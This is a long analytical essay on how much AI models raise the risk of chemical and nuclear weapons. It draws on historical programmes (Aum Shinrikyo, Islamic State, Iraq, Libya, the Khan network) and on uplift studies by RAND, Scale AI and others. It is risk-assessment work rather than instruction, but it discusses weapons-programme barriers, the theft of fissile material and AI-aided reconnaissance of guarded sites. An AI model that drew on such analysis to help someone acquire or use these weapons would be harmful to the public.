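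Confirming even one attack takes a lot of work. The OPCW spent a year investigating an attack on the Syrian town of Marea. It found that 11 people had symptoms of mustard agent exposure, and it identified four perpetrators and two main organisers of the wider programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Islamic State Group Blamed for Chemical Attack in Syria*.

Discovery didn't end this programme quickly. In February 2016 American forces captured one of its leading figures, and his information led to several airstrikes. Recorded attacks still peaked that April, at eight. They stopped only around the time the group lost Mosul in mid-2017, and Strack, writing that October, knew of none since. American intelligence believed a new chemical weapons cell was already forming elsewhere.

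Iraq's own programme in the 1980s was much larger. It had a large production and storage complex at Muthanna, where one bunker held 2,500 rockets filled with sarin. Strack mentions that an error of only 1% in UN inspectors' accounts of Iraq's chemical munitions would mean thousands were missing, which implies a total in the hundreds of thousands. Iraqi forces used chemical weapons repeatedly in the war with Iran, and in 1988 they killed thousands of people with them in the Kurdish town of Halabja. The programme ended only after Iraq lost a war in 1991 and UN inspectors dismantled its plants.

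| | Aum Shinrikyo | Islamic State | Iraq under Saddam Hussein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A small group of leaders, some with scientific training | At least one team of specialists | A state workforce |
| Industry | Its own buildings and a nearly finished plant | Laboratories and industrial sites in captured territory | State production and storage complexes |
| Time | About five years | About three years, after fifteen years of experiments by earlier groups | About a decade |
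| Outcome | 23 deaths and thousands of injuries | At least 76 recorded attacks and hundreds of casualties | Hundreds of thousands of munitions and thousands of deaths |
| What ended it | Police raids after the subway attack | Airstrikes and the loss of Mosul | Defeat in war and UN inspections |

A column for a lone individual would be nearly empty, because someone working alone has no staff to replace them if they get hurt, no industry or territory, and probably couldn't keep going after many failed attempts. An AI model might fill part of the first row by doing some of a specialist colleague's work, but it doesn't change the second row.

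A plot in Australia is closer to the situation that people now worry about. In July 2017, Sydney police arrested two brothers whom they accused of planning to release a toxic gas. An Islamic State organiser in Syria had sent the brothers instructions over the internet, so they had a remote adviser, as users of an AI model do. They had obtained some of the materials but were reportedly still "a mile and a half away" from a working device. The adviser got them through some early stages but not the later ones, as sceptics would predict. But the police stopped them, so nobody knows how much further they would have got with more time. The adviser's organisation had also shipped them explosives for a separate plot, which a chatbot cannot do.

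### What so few cases can support

After Aum's subway attack, several American politicians and scholars predicted that terrorists would use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to cause mass casualties within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that nothing on that scale had happened about 25 years after Aum was active.

*CBRN Annotated Bib*, a survey of the literature on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism, observes that writers who discount the threat cite Aum Shinrikyo's difficulties, while others cite the same case to show that the threat is real. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's article *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* explains that the cult gets so much attention because there are "so few cases on which to base analysis".

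If Aum and the Islamic State are the only two groups outside governments that have made a sustained effort to make chemical weapons, there are too few cases to show whether the danger is serious or remote. Both groups made a chemical agent and hurt people with it. Two successes in two tries are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any true success rate above about 16%. If success means causing deaths on the scale the forecasters feared, neither group succeeded, and zero successes in two tries is compatible with any rate up to about 84%.

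They aren't a fair sample either, because people study these groups for having got so far. If eight others had failed without the public finding out, the share that succeeded in hurting people would be two in ten rather than two in two. Failed efforts easily stay hidden, because the people involved have good reason to keep quiet and governments may keep what they know secret to protect their sources.

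Even successful efforts can be missing from the public record for a while. By early March 1995, Aum had killed people with two nerve agents, but the police had not yet tied the cult to its earlier crimes. A researcher listing known chemical weapons programmes that month could easily have left it out. Danzig's team found gaps and uncertainties even with the leaders' cooperation, and thinks the cult would have been much harder to assess at the time.

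#### Lack of interest or lack of ability

Chemical attacks may be rare because the weapons are hard to make or because few people want to make them. Ten groups that each have a 10% chance of success would produce one success on average, and so would a thousand groups that each have a 0.1% chance. An observer who saw only that one success couldn't tell how many groups had tried. But a perfect AI adviser could raise the number of successes to at most ten in the first case and a thousand in the second.

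Most terrorist groups don't seem very interested in chemical weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes them as conservative organisations that prefer cheap and reliable methods. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Experiments cost money and give the authorities more chances to find a group.

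*Islamic State and Al-Nusra* (Chapman 2017) compares two militant groups that fought in Syria. Both could carry out basic chemical attacks, and they had the same religious justifications and grounds for retaliation. They still used chemical weapons very differently, so basic ability alone can't explain their use of them.

A group's interest in chemical weapons is hard to separate from its ability to make them, though. If a group ignores them because it expects to fail, the difficulty of the work provides the protection, even if the group simply seems uninterested. Asahara was interested for reasons other than the chance of success and stayed interested through years of failure, and the same could be true of others like him.

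### Attacks that need no production

The argument that many stages protect against misuse applies to weapons that somebody has to make. An attacker who uses an existing toxic substance skips production and perhaps other stages, so the number of stages offers little protection. The Islamic State did this in its first year of chemical attacks, using material it had seized.

Such attacks have usually done much less harm than their planners wanted. Strack reports that a series of them by militants in Iraq in 2006 and 2007 killed no more people than the explosives would have alone. He thought that if the Islamic State attacked a Western city with chemicals, it would be far more likely to use something widely available than a military agent, which would greatly limit the number of deaths. An AI model would probably help less with an attack like this, because there is less to explain. It could be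 prevented mostly by people who guard dangerous substances and people who might notice that someone is planning violence.

### Plots in which suspects used AI

The clearest cases from 2025 and 2026 of attackers using AI involve explosives, not chemical weapons. In May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency filed charges over a November 2025 bombing in Delhi. According to reports cited by CSIS, the agency alleged in its charge sheet that the main suspect used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making an explosive device.

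Ryan Brobst, a defence analyst who wrote the opinion article in Breaking Defense, lists several more examples. American police described the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. The attacker died, so there was no trial. Brobst also cites a study that found the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. None of his examples involves chemical weapons. He thinks AI companies pay too little attention to conventional attacks, which kill thousands of people every year.

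These cases show that people planning violence consult AI models, but not that the models made them more capable. People carried out bombings for decades without AI, and the suspect in Delhi allegedly also learned from ordinary videos. The cases also fit CSIS's view that terrorists mostly use new technology to improve on methods they already favour.

The lack of a comparable chemical case is mildly reassuring, but capable models have existed for only a few years, and Aum's effort alone took about five years. Court cases also come late. Indian investigators filed charges six months after the Delhi bombing, so if police had uncovered a chemical plot in the second half of 2026, the details might not yet be public.

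## Nuclear weapons and the scarcity of fissile material

Someone planning a chemical attack can sometimes use a toxic substance that industry already makes, but a nuclear weapon requires fissile material, and no company sells weapons-grade material to private customers. Without it, even a perfectly designed device produces no nuclear explosion. The other stages may be hard too, but much of the protection comes from the difficulty of getting this material. Mueller treats twenty obstacles as equal, but a group with no chance of getting the material would fail even if the other nineteen were trivial.

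Governments have built their controls around the same fact. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace writes that the scientists who built the first bombs already knew American secrecy would not stop other countries from building their own. Knowledge of the physics was spreading, and a determined state could probably work out the engineering. But Panda notes that very few materials will work in a bomb. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on accounting for those materials.

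### Why advice is no substitute for a plant

Uranium is plentiful, but only a small fraction of natural uranium is the kind a bomb needs, and that fraction behaves almost exactly like the rest in chemical reactions. Separating it, a process called enrichment, therefore takes a great many steps, each of which raises its share only slightly. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a reactor has to make it, and another plant has to extract it from dangerously radioactive used fuel. Both routes require specialised buildings, a reliable power supply and a large trained staff, usually for years. According to Panda, only states have ever held the nuclear material in weapons programmes.

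An AI model can supply information about making fissile material, but not the plant needed to make it. That information is more useful to a state that already has the plants. Most of the specialists whom Bajema and Zarka surveyed thought AI could help to improve an enrichment process or find faults in it, though they expected poor data and the complexity of the work to limit the benefit. AI's inability to produce fissile material is therefore most reassuring about people who have no plant.

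### A bomb designed from public sources

The best-known test of whether design knowledge is a barrier is the Nth Country Experiment. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), it ran from May 1964 to April 1967 at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in California whose own first two nuclear tests had failed a decade earlier. The laboratory's managers wanted to know whether a few capable physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons could design one from unclassified information.

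After France tested a bomb in 1960 and became the fourth nuclear power, American analysts began to worry about which country would be next. They called it the "Nth country", which is where the name came from. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes how the experiment worked. The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use public literature and the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid anything secret. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that no expert could give away an answer by their expression. The managers had planned for one year, but the work took nearly three.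 The design took about three person-years of effort.

The physicists thought their design was credible even without a test explosion. The experiment concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon, and a State Department notice said the three had "succeeded in achieving a workable nuclear weapons design". Since the documents became public, people have often cited the experiment as proof that secrecy about bomb design no longer protects anyone.

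#### Objections to the experiment

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, thinks this is unwarranted and perhaps misleading. Government censors removed most of the laboratory's evaluation of the design, and the surviving fragments are unfavourable. The laboratory checked the design with software the three physicists didn't have, and its results disagreed with some of their figures. The evaluators called confidence in the predicted power of the explosion "unwarranted". Wellerstein thinks the hardest part of designing a weapon is being sure it will work. The United States and the Soviet Union gained that confidence from a long series of test explosions.

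When Wellerstein wrote, there was little evidence on the other side. Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, a senior weapons designer at the laboratory, had told the team that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima. Wellerstein considers this too vague to settle the question.

A document that the National Security Archive published in 2025 records Frank telling officials in the 1960s that the experiment had succeeded and that its success was not secret. The claim of success therefore doesn't rest only on what the physicists believed or on an old memory. But Frank edited the experiment's official report, so he wasn't fully independent, and the reasons for his judgement are still secret.

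Even if the design was sound, the team never built the weapon, so nobody had to produce the material, make the parts or assemble them safely. According to an estimate in an appendix to the official report, producing the fissile material would be the main expense. The plants would cost about $60 million to build, at 1960s prices, and about $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. Prices have risen roughly tenfold since. Many governments could afford that, but hardly any private groups.

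Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done the same, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The team also chose a harder design than it needed to, partly because it was a more interesting problem. The evaluators remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. Wellerstein adds that the team was aiming for an explosion large enough to matter to a state, so the experiment is weak evidence of what terrorists might attempt.

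The experiment is still reasonable evidence that a few very able physicists could make a lot of progress on designing a weapon on paper with the libraries of the 1960s. For people like them, an AI model that explains the physics lowers a barrier that was already fairly low. It might help an average physicist more, or make the work take much less than three years. But if design knowledge had been the main obstacle, its spread over the past sixty years should have produced many more nuclear powers. There are nine today, about half as many as Kennedy feared there would be by the 1970s. Selden, who went on to a career in weapons development, thought that a terrorist group could build a nuclear weapon "if they're really technically savvy and have a lot of resources".

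### How hard it is for a state

The political scientist Jacques Hymans asked why so few states have nuclear weapons when a growing number can build them. Some capable states never wanted the weapons enough. Others tried and failed, and specialists disagree about whether technology or management caused the failures.

Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that technology spreads more easily than the ability to use it. A state has to get access to a technology, make it work and integrate it into the rest of its programme, and other states may then counteract the benefit. States transferred sensitive nuclear technology to other states at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002, with limited success. Montgomery cites research by Hymans and others suggesting that rulers who concentrate power in their own hands seek nuclear weapons more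 often than other governments but succeed less often, because they govern badly.

#### Libya and Iraq

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, studied two such rulers using archives and interviews. She recounts in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016) that Muammar Gaddafi's Libya tried for three decades to get nuclear weapons, never came close, and gave up in late 2003.

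Libya had money and bought a lot of equipment, but too few people could use it. It didn't educate enough scientists and engineers, so the programme hired foreigners, including many Egyptians. Some of the Egyptians went on strike in 1977, during a conflict between Libya and Egypt. Libyan scientists often didn't come to work, and the government couldn't easily replace them. Telephones and photocopiers also broke down. The programme spent the 1980s trying to build enrichment equipment, with no results.

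Inspectors later found some of Libya's nuclear equipment still in its crates. Ouagrham-Gormley attributes this to a lack of skill, but Braut-Hegghammer writes that staff left some of it unopened because they feared the country's unsteady electricity supply would damage it. An expert adviser would have helped with the lack of skill but not with the electricity supply.

Iraq had more capable people and did much better, though its programme was chaotic. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein became more determined to get the bomb. In 1985 his leading scientists promised a major breakthrough by 1990, without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody wanted to tell Saddam. When they could no longer hide the delays, they blamed another agency, run by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil. Saddam then put Kamil in charge of the whole programme.

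Kamil threatened to imprison anyone who caused delays on purpose, but never did. He also ignored Saddam's rule against foreign help and bought equipment abroad, and the programme began to make progress. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and the war that followed ended the effort. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would otherwise most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s.

She blames weak institutions for both failures. *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, a summary from CISAC, a Stanford University research centre, explains that Saddam split the Iraqi state into competing parts, while Gaddafi dismantled much of Libya's. A summary of a talk she gave at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation adds that neither ruler made the bomb his top priority, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from poor management and how much from limited commitment. The Iraqi case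 also suggests that bad management can delay a state for many years without stopping it for good.

AI might help with some of these problems. Neither ruler understood nuclear science, and both depended on what their scientists chose to report. A model could have explained the science and suggested hard questions to ask, but a scientist willing to mislead Saddam could also have given the model misleading data. A model might also have made up for some of the engineers Libya lacked, but it would be very unlikely to have reduced absenteeism among those it had.

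#### Pakistan and the stolen plans

Montgomery chose the A.Q. Khan network as a case in which spreading technology should have worked. Khan stole enrichment plans from a European company, used them in Pakistan's programme and later helped Iran, Libya and North Korea. Many accounts describe his network as a supermarket that made the bomb much easier to get.

Montgomery thinks Khan's network slowed most of its customers down. The European company from which Khan stole the design had already abandoned it. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they didn't explain the designers' choices. Pakistan also lacked some of the industry needed to use them. Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how".

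Because the design was shared, intelligence agencies that knew what one customer was buying could also recognise the others' orders. By 2000 the American and British agencies knew of the shipments to Libya, and in 2003 they had a ship carrying parts there intercepted. Knowledge of the equipment later helped sabotage Iran's enrichment programme.

North Korea fits the argument less well. It had probably learned to make the equipment itself by 2009, which added to its stock of weapons. Montgomery points out that the country's first nuclear test, in 2006, used material from another source, so Khan did not speed up its first bomb.

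The Khan case is stronger evidence about copying documents than about AI advice. A good AI model might explain why a design uses one material rather than another and suggest changes to suit a local factory, which a stolen plan can't do. But if a model gave many customers similar advice, they could make similar purchases, which investigators might learn to recognise.

#### Kemp's answer

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that states don't need anything like Khan's network. Basic enrichment technology dates from the 1960s, and Kemp thinks nearly all states could now develop it without foreign help or goods that export controls could stop. Kemp's evidence includes the history of enrichment work in twenty countries and declassified studies by the American and British governments.

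In *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview about the research, Kemp says that the technical barrier faded during the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing improved. The research team interviewed technical directors of enrichment programmes from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. More than a dozen countries had developed the technology independently, and many of them, such as Italy and Sweden, never built weapons.

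Both sides use one of Kemp's comparisons. Pakistan, working from stolen plans, took six years to complete its enrichment design, while countries that developed simpler designs of their own took two years on average. For Montgomery, the six years show how little the stolen plans helped. The two years matter more to Kemp's argument because they suggest that a competent state can manage without such plans. Both readings can be right, but the figures cover only the design, and a country still has to build and run a plant.

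Kemp also accepts part of the argument about management, saying that a state must know how to run a research programme and that their own institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq. So the two sides mostly disagree about how many countries are like Libya, and Kemp expects few are. The twenty countries may make enrichment look easier than it would be elsewhere, since a government is more likely to start a programme if it already has capable engineers. But most states that might want the bomb today are better organised than Gaddafi's Libya was.

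The two sides also disagree about policy. If technical barriers no longer stop states, export controls can do little more than delay them, so Kemp wants governments to address why states want nuclear weapons. Kemp argues that most countries that could build them have held back because they value their trade and alliances more, or because they accept a norm against these weapons. Montgomery agrees that weak motives kept several programmes small, but gives export controls, monitoring and sabotage more credit for holding back the programmes that went further.

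If Kemp is right, AI changes less for states than one might expect, because the barrier it might have removed is already gone. If management is the real obstacle, AI could matter more, but only for governments that would use it well. Kemp also writes that secret enrichment plants are extremely difficult to detect. If so, Allison and Herzog's assumption that detection starts well ahead looks optimistic.

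Enrichment is still infeasible for a lone individual. Libya failed to achieve it in thirty years with a national budget, and the countries that succeeded had their own industries and universities.

### Stealing or buying the material

A group that steals fissile material, or buys it from a thief or a corrupt official, does not need to produce it. The remaining steps are close to the short chain in Bunn's model. AI advice could matter more to such a group, because designing and building a device is much of its remaining work.

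Security at the sites that store the material therefore affects how much harm AI can do. Suppose a group has a 1% chance of getting the material and, if it does, a 20% chance of completing the other steps, for an overall chance of 0.2%. If an AI model raises the 20% to 40%, the overall chance doubles to 0.4%. Governments can cancel that increase by halving the group's chance of getting the material. If they make theft impossible, better advice won't help the group.

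AI could also affect the first figure. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to help groups outside governments mainly with reconnaissance, such as finding weak points in a site's security or supply chain. This information might help someone steal fissile material even if it doesn't help them produce it. For example, if a thief had a 1% chance of success at the worst-guarded of 100 storage sites and a 0.01% chance at each of the others, picking a site at random would give the thief about a 0.02% chance. Knowing which site was worst guarded would raise that to 1%, about fifty times as high.

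The example also suggests that owners can defend against theft by bringing the worst site up to the standard of the rest. Knowing which site was the worst would then give a thief no advantage. The owners can use AI to look for weaknesses too, and they know their sites far better than an outsider does.

Thieves may also need help from someone inside. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a report for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes how the people who run nuclear arsenals leave digital traces through their phones and the companies they deal with. An adversary could use AI and this data to deceive or pressure many of them at once. Employers normally screen staff for poor judgement, doubtful loyalty or vulnerability to blackmail. Shaw and colleagues think this screening is out of date, because it assumes that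 an adversary can't make a reliable employee less reliable. They are writing about nuclear forces, but the screening of people who guard stored material could have the same weakness.

AI could raise both a group's chance of stealing fissile material and its chance of using it, and the two gains would multiply. Nobody has measured how much AI changes either chance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and notes that AI may raise all three.

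A group might also get material from a sympathetic government. Such a government might still refuse, partly because investigators could trace the material to it after an explosion. Shaw and colleagues warn that tracing could become harder if AI helps enrichment spread, because there would be more possible sources.

### What specialists expect AI to change

Three recent publications examine what AI adds to this. Bajema and Zarka surveyed specialists, and most of the nuclear questions drew 20 to 42 responses. Shaw and colleagues interviewed 32 experts and reported the range of their views without seeking a consensus. The Federation of American Scientists held a meeting of more than 60 people in February 2026, mainly about AI in the command of existing nuclear forces, but Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote an essay for it on the spread of nuclear weapons.

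| | Bajema and Zarka | Shaw and colleagues | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups outside governments | Better reconnaissance | Some interviewees fear easier access to fissile material | Not discussed separately |
| States new to nuclear weapons | Help with designs, manufacturing and supplies | Secret enrichment may become easier to develop and hide | Little change without data from nuclear tests |
| Established nuclear powers | Little help with designs they have already refined | New weaknesses in their forces, and some new defences | The largest gains, through faster design |

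The table shows a disagreement about which states benefit. Long expects "the rich will get richer", because AI needs a great deal of data on how nuclear weapons perform, and the United States has the largest collection. Russia, Britain and France might also benefit. Long doubts that AI will affect whether a country gets the bomb unless that country has such data and invests heavily in computer models. China is a possible exception, since it has the money and computers but has carried out far fewer tests.

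Bajema and Zarka think AI may help countries that are new to nuclear weapons work more than it helps established powers, which have already refined their designs. A newcomer could use AI to search the scientific literature, copy existing technology and automate some of its manufacturing.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Long is writing about improving advanced weapons, while a newcomer may only want a first one. AI can greatly help a state that already has nuclear weapons, but that doesn't change who has them. Newcomers matter more to the question of who gets nuclear weapons, and both publications predict that they will still face obstacles. Bajema and Zarka call AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser" in summing up their survey, which also covered chemical and biological weapons.

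Experts disagree more sharply about the material itself. Bajema and Zarka describe fissile material as a barrier that AI doesn't remove. Several experts interviewed by Shaw and colleagues worry that AI combined with advanced manufacturing could weaken it. They think AI might help researchers avoid dead ends, make specialised know-how easier to acquire and perhaps help to find new methods of enrichment. They also stressed how difficult it is to start and sustain a nuclear weapons programme.

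These fears mostly concern what a state or a very well-funded organisation could do. Shaw and colleagues deliberately did not examine whether AI helps people with little ability to get nuclear weapons, so their report is weak evidence about lone individuals. They also don't say how many of the 32 shared the worry. It still deserves to be taken seriously, because a model that helps engineers design a smaller or less visible plant would make fissile material less scarce without producing any itself. AI systems have become much better at scientific research since these interviews, so this part of the specialists' judgement may become outdated sooner than their remarks about buildings and supplies.

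Montgomery expects new technologies to have little overall effect on the spread of nuclear weapons, because other governments respond. For example, AI might help a country develop parts for an enrichment plant, but it might also help inspectors locate the plant. Earlier technological advances didn't lead to a rush of new nuclear powers. That record is somewhat reassuring, but those technologies spread more slowly than AI has.

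Long's forecast also depends on the established powers keeping their test data secret. Bajema and Zarka warn that as these states digitise their weapons information and connect AI to it, they give hackers more to steal. Unlike Pakistan with Khan's plans, a country that stole the data could use AI to make sense of it, but would still need the fissile material.

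## What studies of AI assistance have measured

Specialists' views on what AI will change are forecasts, but since 2023 researchers have also tried to measure its effects. Some test models on questions about dangerous subjects, or compare how well people answer such questions with and without a model's help. Others have volunteers write attack plans for experts to grade. A few have volunteers attempt laboratory work and record what they manage to do.

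Laboratory trials come closest to the work a weapon maker would do, but they take months to plan and run. There have been few of them, and newer models are more capable than the ones they tested. Tests of knowledge are the furthest from that work, but they are quick, so they provide the most up-to-date evidence and already cover models from late 2026.

### Tests of knowledge

DualChem is a chemistry test that Scale AI built with the US government's AI testing centre. Each of its 600 questions about laboratory work could come from an honest researcher or from someone planning harm. Chemists wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. Sehwag reports that more than 30 leading models got about 50% right on average, and the best model got about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on their own and about 48% with a model's help.

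Gains of this size can compound over several answers. If a project needed five correct answers of this kind and none could be checked, the chance of getting all five would be 0.3% at the graduates' unaided rate and 2.5% at their assisted rate, which is about eight times as high but still low.

But graduates with AI help did only about as well as the average model does alone. They may mostly have copied its answers, in which case the test measured the model more than the people. Sehwag's announcement also doesn't say how many graduates took part, which model they used, or whether the unaided ones could search the internet. If they couldn't, the 16-point gain overstates what the model added, because it includes whatever an ordinary search would have given them.

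The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, compares the company's first open-weight model, which anyone can download, with other open-weight models, including some of the newest. The models answered 408 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to chemical weapons. The question writers left out anything they thought too sensitive to publish. The models scored between 59% and 78%, while guessing would score 25%. The test uses the answer a model rates most likely, without letting it reason first, so the scores may understate the models' knowledge.

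Reflection gives no human score for the chemistry questions, so it is hard to tell whether a chemist would score below 78%. It does give one for a biology test on routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. A score of 33% on that test beats the median expert, who answered only questions in their own field. All 13 models scored higher, from 43% to 59%.

Models scored consistently low on another chemistry test, *ChemInsight* (2026), although eight of them were among the latest reasoning models. The test has 203 questions in 50 bundles, each of which gets harder as it goes on, as a research problem might. This doesn't contradict DualChem's results, because scores depend on how hard the questions are, and the same model can do well on one test and badly on another.

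Easy questions also stop being useful once nearly every model can answer them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in biology tests no longer measure new AI capabilities. Recent gains are mostly on difficult tasks, which researchers think are more relevant to real risks.

#### Novices at a computer

A study by Scale AI tested people on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. According to Gupta and colleagues, it included 57 novices and used leading models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Experts took four of the tests with only the internet, and the novices with AI did better than them on three.

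The novices using a model often increased their lead the longer they worked, as one would expect if a model acts like technical support and not just a reference book. But the best model working alone often beat them, so they weren't getting everything they could from the models. Nearly 90% said the models' safeguards caused them little difficulty.

The result is strong evidence about desk work, such as finding information or analysing data. A model can do these tasks for the user, but it can't do tasks that require someone to handle materials.

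### Written plans

Written plans cover more of the production chain than single questions do, because a planner has to fit the stages together. Early trials were in biology and found little effect. In a 2024 RAND study, 15 teams planned attacks, some with models from the summer of 2023 and some with only the internet. The two sets of plans were about equally workable. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild benefit.

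By 2025 the results had begun to change. Gupta and colleagues list an Anthropic trial, with eight to ten people in each condition, that found uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Amodei's estimate that models were doubling or tripling the likelihood of success is similar. But the trial scored people's plans, and a better score doesn't necessarily mean a better chance of carrying the plan out. With so few people in each condition, the ratios could also easily be off by a lot.

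#### A trial with more than 500 people

The much larger study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights is the only one on the list that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios separately. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered and 527 took part. They tested an unreleased model, which participants knew only by a made-up name.

Everyone spent six hours writing a plan. One group had only a search engine, then returned on another day to revise their plans for four hours with the model. A second group had only the search engine and didn't return, and a third had the model from the start. Comparing people who started with the model to people who started without it shows whether AI helps to create a plan. The first group's original and revised plans can be compared to see whether it helps to improve one.

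Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which ones AI had helped with. Some were scientists, and others specialised in terrorism, crime or security. For each stage, the scientists rated how accurate and complete the plan was and how likely the stage was to succeed. The security experts judged practical matters, including whether the authorities would step in. The experts had to grade each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, as the chain rule of probability requires. They then estimated the whole plan's odds of success.

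Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if the same measure improved for both new and revised plans, and each improvement was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. Only the radiological plans met this demanding standard.

| Scenario | Plans made with AI | Model's instruction rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance of delivery | Past cases that got that far | Material uplift |
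|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear (smuggling only) | 91 | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

The estimated chances apply to plans made with AI. Each is the lower of the averages that the scientists and the security experts gave.

The chemical result shows why good answers don't prove uplift. Experts gave high ratings to the model's chemical instruction more often than to its instruction in any other field, yet people with a search engine wrote plans of similar technical quality to those written with the model. The model did help people revise the practical side of their chemical plans, almost enough to count as uplift. Gupta and colleagues don't know why radiological plans benefited more, and they made finding out a high priority. After Amazon added protections, the radiological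 uplift fell below the threshold in a repeat test.

#### What the rule can miss

The finding of no material uplift in chemistry is weaker than it sounds, because the test requires a rise of ten percentage points, while the danger depends on how many times likelier AI makes success. Scientists gave the chemical plans written with AI from the start an average 12% chance of delivery, so plans written without AI would have had to average 2% or less to show material uplift on this measure. A rise from 6% to 12% would double the chance of delivery and still fall short of the threshold.

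The rule can also miss small gains across several stages. If AI raised the chance of success from 40% to 45% at each of five stages, no stage would come close to a ten-point gain, but the chance of completing all five would rise by 80%, from about 1.0% to 1.8%. A study with this many measures will find some large differences by chance, so a strict rule helps protect against false alarms, but it is less suitable for showing that a model is safe.

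The experts' estimates are also uncertain. Scientists gave the chemical plans an 11% chance of releasing the agent and the same 11% chance of causing at least 100 casualties, which implies that nearly every release would cause that many. Of the 387 past chemical plots in the table, 214 led to a release, but only 11, or about one release in twenty, caused 100 or more casualties. Many of the past plots were probably much smaller than the one in the scenario, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large enough to make the experts' figures doubtful.

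The table's 55% success rate may also be too high a standard for plans that start from nothing, if many of the past plotters skipped production by misusing existing substances.

The nuclear figures cover only smuggling. Gupta and colleagues used 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of dangerous nuclear material for comparison. The authorities recovered the material in 19 of these cases. The other four may be the only successes, or others may have gone undiscovered.

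Nobody carried out any of the plans. A volunteer with six hours and no intention of acting might plan worse than a real attacker with months to prepare, or might write confidently about a stage they could not have completed in practice.

#### Most people score zero

Reflection ran a smaller trial in 2026, in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a biological plan. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a more capable open-weight model from China. An expert graded the plans on 14 points. Reflection reports that nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero.

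One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't establish this because nobody in it worked without AI. The typical participant made little or no progress with either model, but the danger comes from people like the one who scored 56, so an average reveals little about the risk. With ten people per model, the trial was too small to estimate how common such people are.

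### Work in the laboratory

A laboratory trial can show whether good advice leads to good work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports by far the largest such trial on Gupta and colleagues' list, which ran from June to August 2025. Its organisers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet for a series of tasks that together resemble real work on viruses. They chose their main measure in advance, so they could not pick whichever result looked best afterwards.

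Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the whole series, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Gupta and colleagues say the rest of the results show a modest benefit at intermediate steps.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. Even allowing for chance, the true completion rate with AI was very probably below about 13%. The trial is much weaker evidence that AI made no difference. Because so few people finished, a rough 95% range for AI's effect runs from cutting the completion rate by about four-fifths to nearly tripling it. Amodei's estimate for a similar period, a doubling or tripling, lies almost entirely within that range.

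#### Ten people at Los Alamos

A much smaller trial shows more clearly where people failed. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had no experience of laboratory biology spent three days trying to get common bacteria to produce a particular protein. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT o1, a model OpenAI first released in 2024.

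| First attempt | Internet only | ChatGPT and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day one | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Passed day two | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed day three | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Completed all three days | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

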